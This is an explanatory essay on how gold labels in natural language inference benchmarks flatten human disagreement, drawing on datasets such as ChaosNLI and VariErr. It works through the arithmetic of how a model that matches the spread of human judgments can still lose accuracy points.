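# When a better model of human disagreement scores as less accurate

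## Gold labels, human disagreement and the claim at issue

Researchers compare language models by running them on test sets, which are fixed collections of questions, called items, each stored with the answer that counts as correct. For many tasks, several people, called annotators, each pick a label for the item from a short list, and the makers of the test set reduce those choices to one, the gold label. A model's accuracy is the share of items on which its answer matches the gold label. This procedure works well when nearly everyone gives the same answer, but when people disagree, a model can be marked wrong for an answer that many people, sometimes most, would also give.

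*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) reports both situations among the errors of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. One item pairs the remark "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit" with the statement "Annexing Cuba is a great idea." The task is to decide whether the remark makes the statement true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Of 100 people who judged the pair, 69 chose contradiction and 31 chose neutral. The gold label is contradiction, so the model's answer, neutral, counts as an error. Neutral is defensible, though, because the speaker predicts that the Cubans would object but doesn't say whether that makes annexation a bad idea.

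The other item pairs "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's" with "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best." Of 100 people, 66 chose entailment, 32 neutral and 2 contradiction. The model chose entailment, which also counts as an error because the gold label, from an earlier panel of five, is neutral.

A model can also gain points for an answer that most people did not choose. A third item pairs "Sorry but that's how it is" with a statement that this is how things are and nobody apologises for it. People split 48 for entailment, 40 for contradiction and 12 for neutral. The gold label and the model's answer were both contradiction, so the model earned full credit.

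### How an item gets its gold label

Much of the evidence about disagreement comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task in these examples. Each item pairs a text, called the premise, with a statement about it, called the hypothesis. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, an early large NLI dataset built from photo captions. Many NLI items are easy. For example, all five SNLI annotators agreed that "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport."

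Bowman and colleagues also knew that the correct label can depend on whether two sentences describe the same event. In one of their examples, a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts a sentence about a boat sinking in the Atlantic if both describe one event, but the pair is neutral if there may have been two boats. They wanted a single correct label for every pair, so they had both sentences describe the same photographed scene, which removes most of this ambiguity.

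The Cuba and Liddy items come from MNLI, a collection of 433,000 pairs introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). MNLI was modelled on SNLI, but its texts come from ten genres, including telephone calls, fiction and travel guides. For each text, a paid worker wrote one statement that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The category the worker intended was the pair's first label. For the items reserved for development and testing, four more workers then labelled each pair, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label. Just under 2% of items had no such majority and are excluded from standard scoring. All five labels were the same for 58.2% of items, and 88.7% of individual labels matched the gold label. Williams and colleagues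 had labelled 1% of these items themselves and paid a one-dollar bonus each time a worker's label matched theirs. The bonus encourages care, and possibly also guessing what the researchers would say.

A gold label carries no record of the margin by which it won. For the SNLI caption "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella", the statement adds that the woman is happy and that the costume is a fairy's. Three annotators chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, and the item counts exactly as much as one with five identical votes. Nor do three votes out of five settle what a larger group would say. Suppose five people, drawn at random from a population with the shares that the 100 people showed, label the Liddy item. Neutral wins at least three votes with probability

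10 × 0.32³ × 0.68² + 5 × 0.32⁴ × 0.68 + 0.32⁵ ≈ 0.19.

About one panel in five would therefore produce the gold label that MNLI has, against the view of two thirds of the population. (The real five were not quite a random draw, since one of them wrote the statement with a label in mind.)

Some test sets do not use a vote to set their gold labels. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) traces how a benchmark in six languages got its labels from two annotators per prompt. When the two disagreed and no third pass followed, the pipeline kept the first annotator's label in 98.7% of cases. This happened on 10.6% of prompts, and the released labels do not show it.

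The model's output is also reduced to a single label. Madaan and colleagues present the pair with lettered options and take the letter the model makes most probable as its answer. Top-choice accuracy is the share of items on which that answer equals the gold label, so it doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the other labels. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, give a small example of the information this loses. If people's shares for three labels are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a model that picks the 0.3 label and a model that picks the 0.1 label are counted as equally wrong, although three times as many people chose the first model's label.

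### Terms for disagreement

An item's human label distribution is the share of a stated population that would give it each possible label. Researchers can't observe this distribution directly, so they estimate it with a soft label, which is the share of the item's annotators who chose each label. For the Cuba item, the soft label is 0.69 contradiction, 0.31 neutral and 0 entailment. Li and colleagues treat even 100 labels per item as an empirical target with sampling error.

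Those 100 labels come from ChaosNLI, a dataset presented in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020). The labels were collected from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a screening test, and therefore represent screened crowd workers reading English. Nie and colleagues took only SNLI and MNLI items whose gold label had received three of five votes, so ChaosNLI has far more disagreement than the test sets it came from.

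With 100 labels per item, the majority label differed from the gold label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items, or roughly 4% and 5% of the full development sets. For example, one text describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is "A woman is listening to music." The original panel chose entailment by three to two, but 93 of the 100 later annotators chose neutral. The majority label can therefore depend on who is on the panel. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026) had five new people label 225 SNLI items whose gold label was neutral, and the majority chose entailment on 31 of them.

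An item is contested when a substantial share of annotators reject the majority label. There is no agreed cut-off, but the Cuba item (31 of 100 reject the majority label) and the Liddy item (34 of 100) would qualify under most cut-offs. The headphones item would not, because people agree about it almost completely, but its gold label doesn't match their answer. Disagreement among people and a poor gold label are different faults in a test, though the Liddy item has both.

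Some differences between annotators are plausible because more than one label is defensible, while others are errors, such as slips of attention. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" only for the first kind, and prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all hold. A soft label contains both kinds, and the share of annotators who chose each label is not enough to tell them apart.

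### The claim and its four premises

Researchers who reread a strong model's errors often conclude that many were not errors. In *Stands to Reason*, Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues (2025) tested five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on whether a phrase in a sentence is idiomatic or literal. Three of the researchers then reread a sample of the answers marked wrong against the gold labels. For the three larger models, they judged 33% to 60% of those answers valid, because the gold label was wrong or the sentence was ambiguous. For the two smaller models, they judged 0% to 7% valid. They conclude that the larger models may be more accurate than their scores indicate.

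The samples held only 15 errors per model and dataset, so 60% means nine answers. Phelps and colleagues also offer a simple explanation for the pattern, which is that a model that gets nearly all the clear items right will make most of its remaining errors on unclear ones. That could be true even of a model whose probabilities are nothing like the spread of human opinion. Their larger models also generally scored higher than the two smallest, though perhaps their scores were not as high as they should have been.

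The claim at issue here is stronger, that a larger model can score below a smaller one because it better models how people judge. Research on offensive language comes closer to showing this. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) compares two methods of getting labels from language models, one of which is designed to include several perspectives. The methods gave different answers on 973 of 3,057 items. These were mostly items that the majority of annotators called inoffensive, but that the multi-perspective method and a minority of annotators called offensive. *Bridging the Gap* counts the method's answers on these items as closer to the human label distribution, though they are false positives when scored against the majority label. It also finds that the method still captures disagreement poorly overall, so the example illustrates the claim better than it proves it.

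Set out as an argument, the claim has four premises:

1. The disagreement on the items in question is real variation and not error.
2. The larger model's label probabilities are closer to the human label distribution than the smaller model's are.
3. The points that the larger model loses come from the way the test turns answers into a score.
4. Matching people is what the task is for.

If all four premises hold, the lower accuracy is a scoring artifact, a drop caused by the metric or the gold labels rather than by any loss of ability. If not, it may be a genuine regression, meaning the model has become worse at what the test is meant to measure. Any one premise can be false while the other three are true, and evidence for one is usually not evidence for the others.

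Disagreement among annotators can come from mistakes rather than real variation. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an attempt to collect NLI labels for sentences like "she began the book", where the reader has to supply the activity. Annotators disagreed mostly because they had trouble imagining a different scenario, and typically only one label was correct, so a model that reproduced their spread of answers would also reproduce their mistakes.

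Larger models are also not reliably closer to people. Nie and colleagues compared base and large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. Every large version had higher accuracy than its base version but label probabilities further from people's, which is the reverse of what the claim needs. Madaan and colleagues report the opposite trend with size for newer models, but there are still exceptions. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) had models classify TikTok posts related to a German state election and looked at the three questions on which annotators agreed least. Using two measures of distance on each question, they found Google's mid-sized Gemma 3 model at least as close to people as the largest Gemma 3 in five of six comparisons. In the Qwen 2.5 VL family, the largest model was closest in four of six.

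Even if the larger model matches people better overall, its lost points may have another source, such as clear items that it now gets wrong. On the Cuba item, a model that matched people perfectly would give contradiction a probability of 0.69, answer contradiction and receive the point. Llama lost the point because its most probable label was not the most common human one. The gold label does penalize a perfect match on the Liddy item, where such a model would answer entailment and lose the point. Replacing the old gold labels with the 100-person majority raised the model's accuracy on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI only from 64.0% to 69.7%. The remaining errors could be minority readings like the one on Cuba or ordinary mistakes.

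Finally, the goal of a task may not be to match people's answers. For "What is the capital of Italy?", one of Plank's examples, the sensible standard is the one correct answer. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* for preserving human label variation as a value in itself, but they accept that some settings require a single decision, as when a court has to issue a binding ruling.

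Researchers disagree about the purpose of NLI. Bowman and colleagues designed SNLI so that each pair would have one correct label, whereas Nie and colleagues think the task is to model the inferences people actually make, and want models scored against the whole distribution of opinion. On the older view, either the 31 people who chose neutral for the Cuba item misread it or the item does not belong in the test, while on the newer view a good model should predict their answers too.

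## Disagreement as information and disagreement as error

The first premise is that the disagreement is real variation and not error. Whether it holds depends on why people disagree. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) studied 450 ChaosNLI items and 60 MNLI items on which no label had won a majority, and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories under three headings: uncertain meaning, gaps in the instructions and annotators' habits. Research on offensive language identifies differences in values as another cause.

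### Why people give different labels

Some texts have more than one reading. In one item, the text says that a park opened in 1935 and received Corbett's name after India became independent. Given the statement "The park used to be named after Corbett," 36 of 100 people chose entailment, 34 neutral and 30 contradiction. The statement is true in that the park did bear Corbett's name at some point, but "used to" also suggests that the name has since changed, which the text doesn't support.

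People can also understand a text the same way but disagree about where a word stops applying. In an MNLI example from a telephone call, a speaker complains that a place, possibly a stadium, is too small and says about 40,000 people squeezed in. Five annotators compared this with the statement "It doesn't hold many people." Three chose entailment and two chose contradiction, depending on whether they thought 40,000 was many.

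*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates differing values with an invented example. Two annotators decide whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One always answers yes, the other always answers no, and both stand by their answers later. They have different thresholds for offence, so rereading the sentence would not make them agree.

Carelessness is easier to recognise when annotators write down their reasons. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) includes an item about people who made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence there. The statement to be judged is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction, but one also chose entailment, explaining that both sentences "suggest that the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence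 mentions a speaker, so the annotator may have had a different item in mind.

Finally, annotators can misread or stretch the instructions. ChaosNLI defines entailment as "definitely correct". In one example, the text gives the share of empty beds at a hospital company, and the statement repeats the figure but adds "said the report", though the text mentions no report. On a strict reading the answer is neutral, but three of the original five annotators and 97 of the 100 later ones chose entailment. The instructions also don't cover every case. They do not explain how one question could entail or contradict another, and when annotators had to compare "Where is art?" with "What is the place of virtue?", 59 chose neutral and 40 chose contradiction.

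### What the counts leave out

The soft label doesn't show which of these causes produced a disagreement. In one item, Sir James nods after someone calls a thing absurd, and the statement is that Sir James thinks it's absurd. People split 63 for entailment, 35 for neutral and 2 for contradiction. A nod usually means agreement but not always, so both common answers are defensible. In another item, the text says that something sounds convincing in the mouths of the white townsfolk of Salisbury, North Carolina, and the statement is that the townsfolk think it sounds convincing. The split was almost the same, at 68, 27 and 5. But the text doesn't say who finds it convincing, and Jiang and de Marneffe suspect that people chose entailment because the two sentences share so many words. If they are right, the majority is wrong, and a model that matches the soft label will make the same error.

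High agreement is also weak evidence that a text has only one reading. After reading a text about waves of technological advance, 82 of 100 people accepted a statement about electronics, though technology includes much else. People also accept some small unsupported additions far more often than others. Almost everyone accepted the addition of "said the report", whereas 32 accepted the addition of "American" to a statement about current history, and only 7 accepted the claim that people can hire windsurfing equipment "all year round".

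Even when both labels are reasonable, the same percentage can describe different states of mind. On the Sir James item, every annotator might think the statement is probably true and differ only on whether "probably" is enough for entailment. On the park item, each annotator might be certain, but of a different reading. If so, the share of people who chose entailment gives some indication of how strongly a single reader believes the Sir James statement, but it doesn't describe any one person's belief about the park item. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that sliding scales or written explanations could distinguish the two cases.

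They classified most of the disagreement as coming from the sentences. Of the 389 first-round items with an identifiable cause, they attributed 113 solely to inferences that are likely but not certain, like the nod, and 65 solely to the meaning of a word. They attributed 53 solely to annotators' habits. This supports the first premise for NLI, but only moderately, because a single annotator with linguistic training classified the first-round items and had to judge what other people were probably thinking.

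*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) goes further and argues that NLI models should represent disagreement as a sign of coexisting interpretations rather than as noise to resolve. This fits the park item well but not the Jesuit item, where one of the "interpretations" was a slip.

### Asking annotators for reasons

Weber-Genzel and colleagues designed VariErr NLI to separate informative disagreement from error. Three computational linguistics students and one of the researchers labelled 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI. They could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 label-reason pairs. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs for each item, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counts as an error on an item if nobody who gave it still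 endorses their own reason for it.

The annotators failed to endorse 221 of their own pairs, spread over 188 of the 500 items. Removing the errors lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. So about a third of the excess over one label per item was error in the annotators' own judgment, and the rest was variation they were prepared to defend. A stricter test, which keeps a label only if at least two of the other three annotators accept one of the reasons for it, lowers the average to 1.28 and so counts most of the excess as error.

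The two standards can also conflict on a single label. One text says a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement says they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text gives cents, not dollars. This annotator later rejected that reason, but two of the other three accepted it. The reverse is more common and occurs with neutral labels, where the annotators who chose them often stood by them when their colleagues did not accept them.

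Neither standard identifies errors perfectly. An annotator who consistently misunderstands the task will endorse the same mistake twice. And because the annotators saw everyone's reasons before judging their own, some may have given up a defensible reading after seeing a more persuasive one. Still, a model probably should not have to predict a label that its own annotator won't defend.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested how well vote counts identify these errors. They ranked the 878 combinations of item and label from most to least suspicious and scored each ranking by average precision, which is 100 when every error comes ahead of every valid label. A random order scored 14.7. Ranking by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators had chosen the label scored 32.5, and counting the judgments of the other three VariErr annotators scored 46.5. Three trained people who had read the reasons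 were thus more useful than 100 votes, though the comparison slightly favours them because they judged the same reasons that the annotators who wrote them later accepted or rejected. The best method combined the four annotators' votes with signals from training a model and reached only 50.4, so none of the methods tested can reliably clean a soft label after the fact.

### Confidence and a statistical model

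If people disagreed because they were guessing, they should report low confidence. Riedler and colleagues tested this in VariNLI-VE, the dataset behind their relabelling of 225 neutral SNLI items. Five people from a pool of 21 judged each item twice, first with the original caption and later with the photograph it describes. Each time they gave a label, a reason and a confidence score from 1 to 6.

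On the text version, average confidence was 5.39 when all five agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two. On the image version, it was 5.41 and 4.76. People were less sure on split items but still fairly confident, and Riedler and colleagues conclude that disagreement can reflect competing interpretations that people hold with confidence. That confidence makes guessing an unlikely explanation for most of the splits, but it doesn't rule out error, because someone who has misread a sentence can be just as confident as someone who has read it correctly.

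The photographs did not settle the disagreements either. Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. In one item, a dog plays with a football and the statement is that the dog is happy. Three people chose neutral and two chose entailment for the caption, and each of them gave the same answer for the photograph. Those who chose neutral thought that nobody can tell whether a dog is happy, so seeing the dog did not help them decide. Another item went from five neutral votes to a three-way split. The caption mentions a man, a gun and a dog, and the statement is that a hunter is posing with his dog. After seeing the photograph, some annotators focused on the hunting and others on the man shooting rather than posing.

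Chew and colleagues approach the problem with a statistical model borrowed from survey research and psychological testing. They treat a label as a measurement, and write an annotator's underlying tendency to give the correct label as

μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt.

Here μ_j is the true label of item j, β_j is the item's difficulty, ρ_i represents the lasting tendencies of annotator i, and σ_ijt represents passing influences such as fatigue on occasion t. For tasks where the truth may differ between people, μ_j becomes μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is a stable difference in how annotator i reads item j. Only δ_ij corresponds to human label variation in Plank's sense, but a single round of labels mixes it with the other terms.

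They fitted versions of this model to VariErr. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus label, the odds of error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. For an otherwise typical item and annotator, the probability of error rose from roughly 6% to 35%. When they defined an error as a label that its own annotator later rejected, the odds of error were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Annotators departed from the consensus more often on these items, but they were also more likely to stand by their labels.

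This shows how much depends on the definition of error, but the size of both effects needs caution because the measure of ambiguity already contains part of the result. Chew and colleagues count an item as ambiguous if annotators judged more than one of its labels valid, and such items almost inevitably have more labels that differ from the consensus. Likewise, when an author rejects a stray label, the item is more likely to be left with one valid label and so count as unambiguous.

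Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits the idea of individual truths better than the idea of one shared truth. Their evidence comes from a further model of how often one annotator accepts another's label and reason. If there were one truth, most of the variation should lie between items. The estimated variance was 0.94 between items, 1.16 between the people judging, 0.23 between particular pairs of annotators and 0.02 between the people who wrote the labels. That looks more like a mixture, with some items hard for everyone and some judges stricter than others. The estimates are also rough, because there were only four annotators. Chew and colleagues warn that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut, such as relying on word overlap.

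### Removing unreliable annotators

A simpler way to reduce error is to drop the annotators who cause it. Some paid online workers click through without reading, and a common remedy is to remove anyone whose labels look unusual. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on two datasets in which other quality checks had already identified the spammers. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 207 crowd workers answered a survey about their work, and 40 were spammers.

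The filters often removed honest people who disagreed and kept the spammers. On the survey, no method classified annotators more accurately than keeping everyone. On the harmful-language data, two methods helped a little, and accuracy was best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of annotators. Once removals passed about 5%, the average ratings on both datasets drifted from those of the genuine annotators. The filters also tended to make opinion look more uniform than it was.

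The reason is that the methods assume spammers answer at random, and the real ones mostly didn't. Most spammers' labels were indistinguishable from those of genuine annotators, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who clicks "no" on every item will agree with the majority whenever "no" is the common answer, and can look more reliable than a careful person with a minority view. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only these two with the necessary records, so the 5% figure may not apply to other tasks. The mechanism probably does, since any filter that rewards agreement will give lower scores to annotators who dissent.

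Nie and colleagues avoided this problem in ChaosNLI by testing workers only on items with an almost undisputed answer, so a worker could disagree with everyone on contested items and still pass. They collected 50 labels for each candidate item and kept the items on which more than 95% of people agreed. Workers had to get five of these right before they could start, and then saw more of them during training and at random among the real items. About 40% failed the entry test for the SNLI and MNLI parts, and the later checks blocked others.

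Even so, the average accuracy of the remaining workers on the undisputed items levelled off at around 92%. A group of 100 screened people will therefore produce several wrong labels on an easy item, and possibly more on a hard one. When 5 or 10 people in 100 choose a label, carelessness could explain all of them, and a model that gives the label no probability may interpret the item better. Carelessness is a much less plausible explanation for the 31 people who chose neutral on the Cuba item.

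### Datasets that keep every label

A dataset that releases each annotator's label, instead of only an aggregate, is called perspectivist. The table below lists some widely used ones, along with others used mainly to estimate the overall spread. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, which adds human judgments to the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. *GoEmotions* (2020) covers emotions in Reddit comments, and *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, 2022) covers posts from the social network Gab. The last four rows are the datasets from LeWiDi-2025, a competition on learning with disagreements.

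| Dataset | Material | Items | Annotators per item | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | Sentence pairs and short stories | 4,645 | 100 | One of three NLI labels, or the likelier of two explanations |
| CIFAR-10H | Photographs of 32 × 32 pixels | 10,000 | About 51 | One of ten classes, such as cat or ship |
| GoEmotions | Reddit comments | 58,012 | 3 or 5 | One or more of 27 emotions, or neutral |
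| Gab Hate Corpus | Posts from Gab | 27,665 | At least 3 | Hate speech or not, with more detailed labels |
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | Situations and replies | 7,036 | 4 to 6 | Sarcasm from 1 to 6 |
| MultiPICo | Posts and replies in nine languages | 18,778 | 2 to 21, about 5 on average | Ironic or not |
| Paraphrase Detection | Pairs of questions | 500 | 4 | Similarity of meaning from −5 to 5 |
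| VariErr NLI | Sentence pairs | 500 | 4 | One or more of three NLI labels |

These datasets record more than one kind of disagreement. Each CIFAR-10H photograph shows something definite, so if people split between cat and dog, some of them are wrong. The split is still useful because it shows how much a viewer can tell from so few pixels. Whether a reply is sarcastic is less clear-cut, and even the opinion of the person who wrote it may not settle the question.

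How likely a minority label is to be an error also depends on the instructions. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) classes GoEmotions and the Gab Hate Corpus as prescriptive, which means annotators had to apply a given definition rather than their own opinion. For Gab, the definition covers language that dehumanizes people, attacks their dignity, incites violence or supports a hateful ideology. Annotators can misapply such a definition, so a minority label is more likely to be an error than it would be if they were asked only whether the post offends them.

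### Predicting the spread and predicting the person

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, set competitors two tasks. Task A was to predict the soft label, which is the distribution of the annotators' answers, and Task B was to predict the answer of each annotator, identified by a code. For one item, four annotators rated how similar in meaning "Have you seen an alien craft?" is to "Have you ever seen an alien?", and gave scores of −1, −3, 5 and 4. A system gets full marks on Task A if it gives each of those scores a probability of one quarter. For Task B, it must also match each score to the annotator who gave it. A system that swapped the two high scorers with the two low scorers could still get full marks on Task A, but it would be wrong about all four annotators on Task B.

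A system that solves Task B can add up its predictions to solve Task A, and the three leading teams did this. Opt-ICL came first overall on both tasks. It used a large language model with extra training on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, and its prompts contained as many of the annotator's earlier labels as would fit. DeMeVa came second. It also used a large language model and gave it ten examples per annotator. The third team, twinhter, used a much smaller model based on BERT and trained it on texts paired with information about the annotator.

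The following errors are for Task B, and lower is better. Some columns use different scales, so errors can be safely compared only within a column.

| System | Sarcasm | Irony (MultiPICo) | Paraphrase | VariErr NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Always the most frequent label | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

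The small model won clearly on the two datasets with 500 items and the same four annotators throughout. On Task A, it also had the lowest error on both, but its lead on paraphrases was small enough to count as a statistical tie, and it shared first place on VariErr with a team that had entered only that contest. Another small model, from the team PromotionGo, tied with Opt-ICL for first place on the irony part of Task A.

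With only four annotators, a small model is trained on hundreds of examples from each person, which may be why fine-tuning worked so well. The leading systems on these two datasets also used the annotators' written explanations as input. An annotator's explanation for an item reveals most of the answer, so good scores on these datasets don't necessarily show that a system could predict someone's judgment of a new sentence. On MultiPICo, which has 506 annotators, only Opt-ICL did significantly better than always guessing the most frequent label.

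The VariErr part of the competition has another weakness as a test of human label variation. It uses the first-round labels, including those that the annotators themselves later refused to endorse, which make up about 11% of the pairs. Competitors gained points by predicting these as well.

### Whose judgments a dataset records

A soft label estimates the opinions of the population its annotators were drawn from, which is seldom the general public. ChaosNLI records the judgments of screened crowd workers. All 82 GoEmotions raters were native English speakers from India, judging comments from a largely American website. VariNLI-VE relied mainly on first-year master's students in computer science, and most of its annotators learned English as a second language. These groups may well agree with the wider public about whether a dog is happy, but nobody can tell from the datasets alone.

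A large number of items doesn't help with this. The Gab Hate Corpus contains 86,529 labels, but *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) reports that they come from 18 people, some of whom labelled far more posts than others. A model could match the corpus's soft labels closely by learning the views of the few most active annotators. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in LeWiDi-2025, where every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. The results therefore show how well systems predict people whose labels they have already seen, but not how well they would predict anyone else.

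Knowing an annotator's background may not be enough to fill the gap. When the Opt-ICL team removed different parts of its prompts, examples of a person's past labels mattered a great deal and demographic details hardly at all. The McMaster team, however, got better results from a smaller model by adding nationality and ethnicity. Perhaps these details help mainly when a system has little other information.

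Some researchers choose their panels to represent particular viewpoints. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* describes a hate-speech dataset with six annotators per post, three of them Muslim immigrants in the UK and three with a Western background. If the three Muslim annotators call a post hateful and the other three do not, the soft label is an even split. That split results from recruiting equal numbers from each group, and it doesn't measure how many people in Britain would find the post hateful. A model that gave both labels a probability of one half would match the soft label exactly but would miss that the two groups disagree.

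## How matching people can cost accuracy

The third premise is that the larger model loses points because of how the test turns answers into a score. This is harder to satisfy than it may seem. Suppose a model's label probabilities equal the human label distribution on every item, and the test scores only the model's most probable label. If the gold label is the most common human label, the model scores 100% however divided people are, leaving aside exact ties. If each gold label instead comes from one person picked at random, the model still does as well as any model can. On an item with human shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first label agrees with that person 60% of the time, and the other two agree less often.

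Disagreement alone therefore can't make a model that matches people perfectly score lower than one that matches them less well. There must be another cause, and the four main candidates are that the test samples the model's answers at random, that people are almost evenly split, that the gold labels come from other people or other rules, or that the model gives an answer the test doesn't accept.

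### Answers drawn at random

A language model gives each possible answer a probability. Its output can be either the most probable answer or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. Sampled accuracy is the share of items on which the randomly drawn label equals the gold label. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, a model whose probabilities match those shares exactly will draw the majority label 60% of the time, while a model that always gives the majority label will agree with it 100% of the time.

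A model that matches the human label shares still scores lower than one that always gives the top label if the gold label is a randomly drawn annotator's answer. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the matching model's sampled answer agrees with the annotator's with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, compared with 0.60 for the other model. In general, if p_k is the share of people who choose label k and q_k is the model's probability for it, expected agreement is the sum of p_k × q_k. This is an average of the human shares, weighted by the model's probabilities, so it is highest when the model puts all its probability on the most common label. A model can therefore raise its expected sampled accuracy by overstating how much people agree.

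The reward can be large enough to hide real mistakes. Suppose a weaker model is always certain of its answer but picks the majority label on only seven in ten items like this one. It scores 70% against the majority label, while a model that matches people perfectly scores 60%.

The penalty depends on a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.7, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05, so the model agrees with the majority label 69% of the time instead of 60%.

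In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), language models rated each of a set of responses ten times at that temperature, and at least one rating in five differed from the model's own most frequent rating. That much variation is enough to move a score by many points, though the result doesn't indicate that the variation resembled human disagreement.

Many evaluations avoid the problem by taking the most probable answer. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, describe this as the typical practice when language models judge text quality, but they got better results by taking the mean of the model's distribution. Madaan and colleagues also used the most probable answer, so random draws can't explain the points Llama lost on MNLI.

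### Near ties

Top-choice accuracy ignores how close the top two labels are. Suppose 52% of people would choose entailment and 48% neutral. A model that assigns a probability of 0.49 to entailment and 0.51 to neutral is off by only 3 percentage points, but its answer counts as wrong because its top choice is neutral. A model that assigns 0.90 to entailment and 0.10 to neutral is off by 38 points, yet its answer counts as correct.

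*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. Unless two measures of performance always rise together, they will give opposite rankings for some models and some human ratings. Agreement with the majority label and distance from the human distribution can conflict in this way. The theorem does not establish how often such reversals occur.

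A model that closely matches the human shares can lose accuracy only on items where the vote is close. If each of its probabilities is within ε of the human share, its top choice can differ from the majority label only where that label leads the model's choice by 2ε or less in the human vote. On the item "Sorry but that's how it is", people split 48 to 40 between the top two labels, so errors of 4 points are enough to change the answer. On the Cuba item, people split 69 to 31, a gap too wide for small errors to explain Llama's answer of neutral. Its probability for at least one of those two labels was 19 points or more away from the human share.

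Near ties can lower a model's accuracy on a test by at most the share of items that are that close. The actual reduction depends on the direction of the model's errors. If they fall on both sides equally often, the model will still get about half of these items right, and a more confident model will score higher on them only if it picks the right side more often than that. But a model that consistently leans a little too far towards neutral could get nearly every item wrong where neutral is a close second.

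The majority label is itself doubtful on closely split items. When the true split is 52 to 48, a panel of 100 people will put the less popular label ahead about 31% of the time and produce a tie another 7% of the time.

Madaan and colleagues found that the largest Llama model's accuracy fell clearly as human opinion became more divided, while the smallest model showed a weaker trend. The larger model's remaining errors are therefore mostly on sentences where people disagree. Near ties between labels would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if ambiguous sentences were harder for the model.

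### Gold labels from a small panel

Most gold labels come from far fewer than 100 people. If 60% of a population would choose one label and 40% the other, a randomly drawn panel of five picks the minority label about 32% of the time, by the same calculation used for the Liddy item. The table below gives this probability for other panel sizes and splits between two labels.

| People on the panel | 52/48 split | 60/40 split | 70/30 split | 90/10 split |
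|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 47% | 35% | 22% | 3% |
| 5 | 46% | 32% | 16% | 1% |
| 25 | 42% | 15% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

On items with a 60/40 split, a perfect match would score about 68% against the labels of a five-person panel. However, the panel's bad luck hurts other models too. Suppose a model agrees with the population majority on a share A of these items, and the panel's errors have nothing to do with the model's. Its expected score is

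0.68 × A + 0.32 × (1 − A) = 0.32 + 0.36 × A.

A model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 64.4%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 60.8%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 3.6, but the better model is still expected to score higher.

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the formula for any number of labels. If there are c labels and each gold label has the same probability η of changing to a random wrong one, a true accuracy of A becomes

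η/(c − 1) + A × (1 − cη/(c − 1)).

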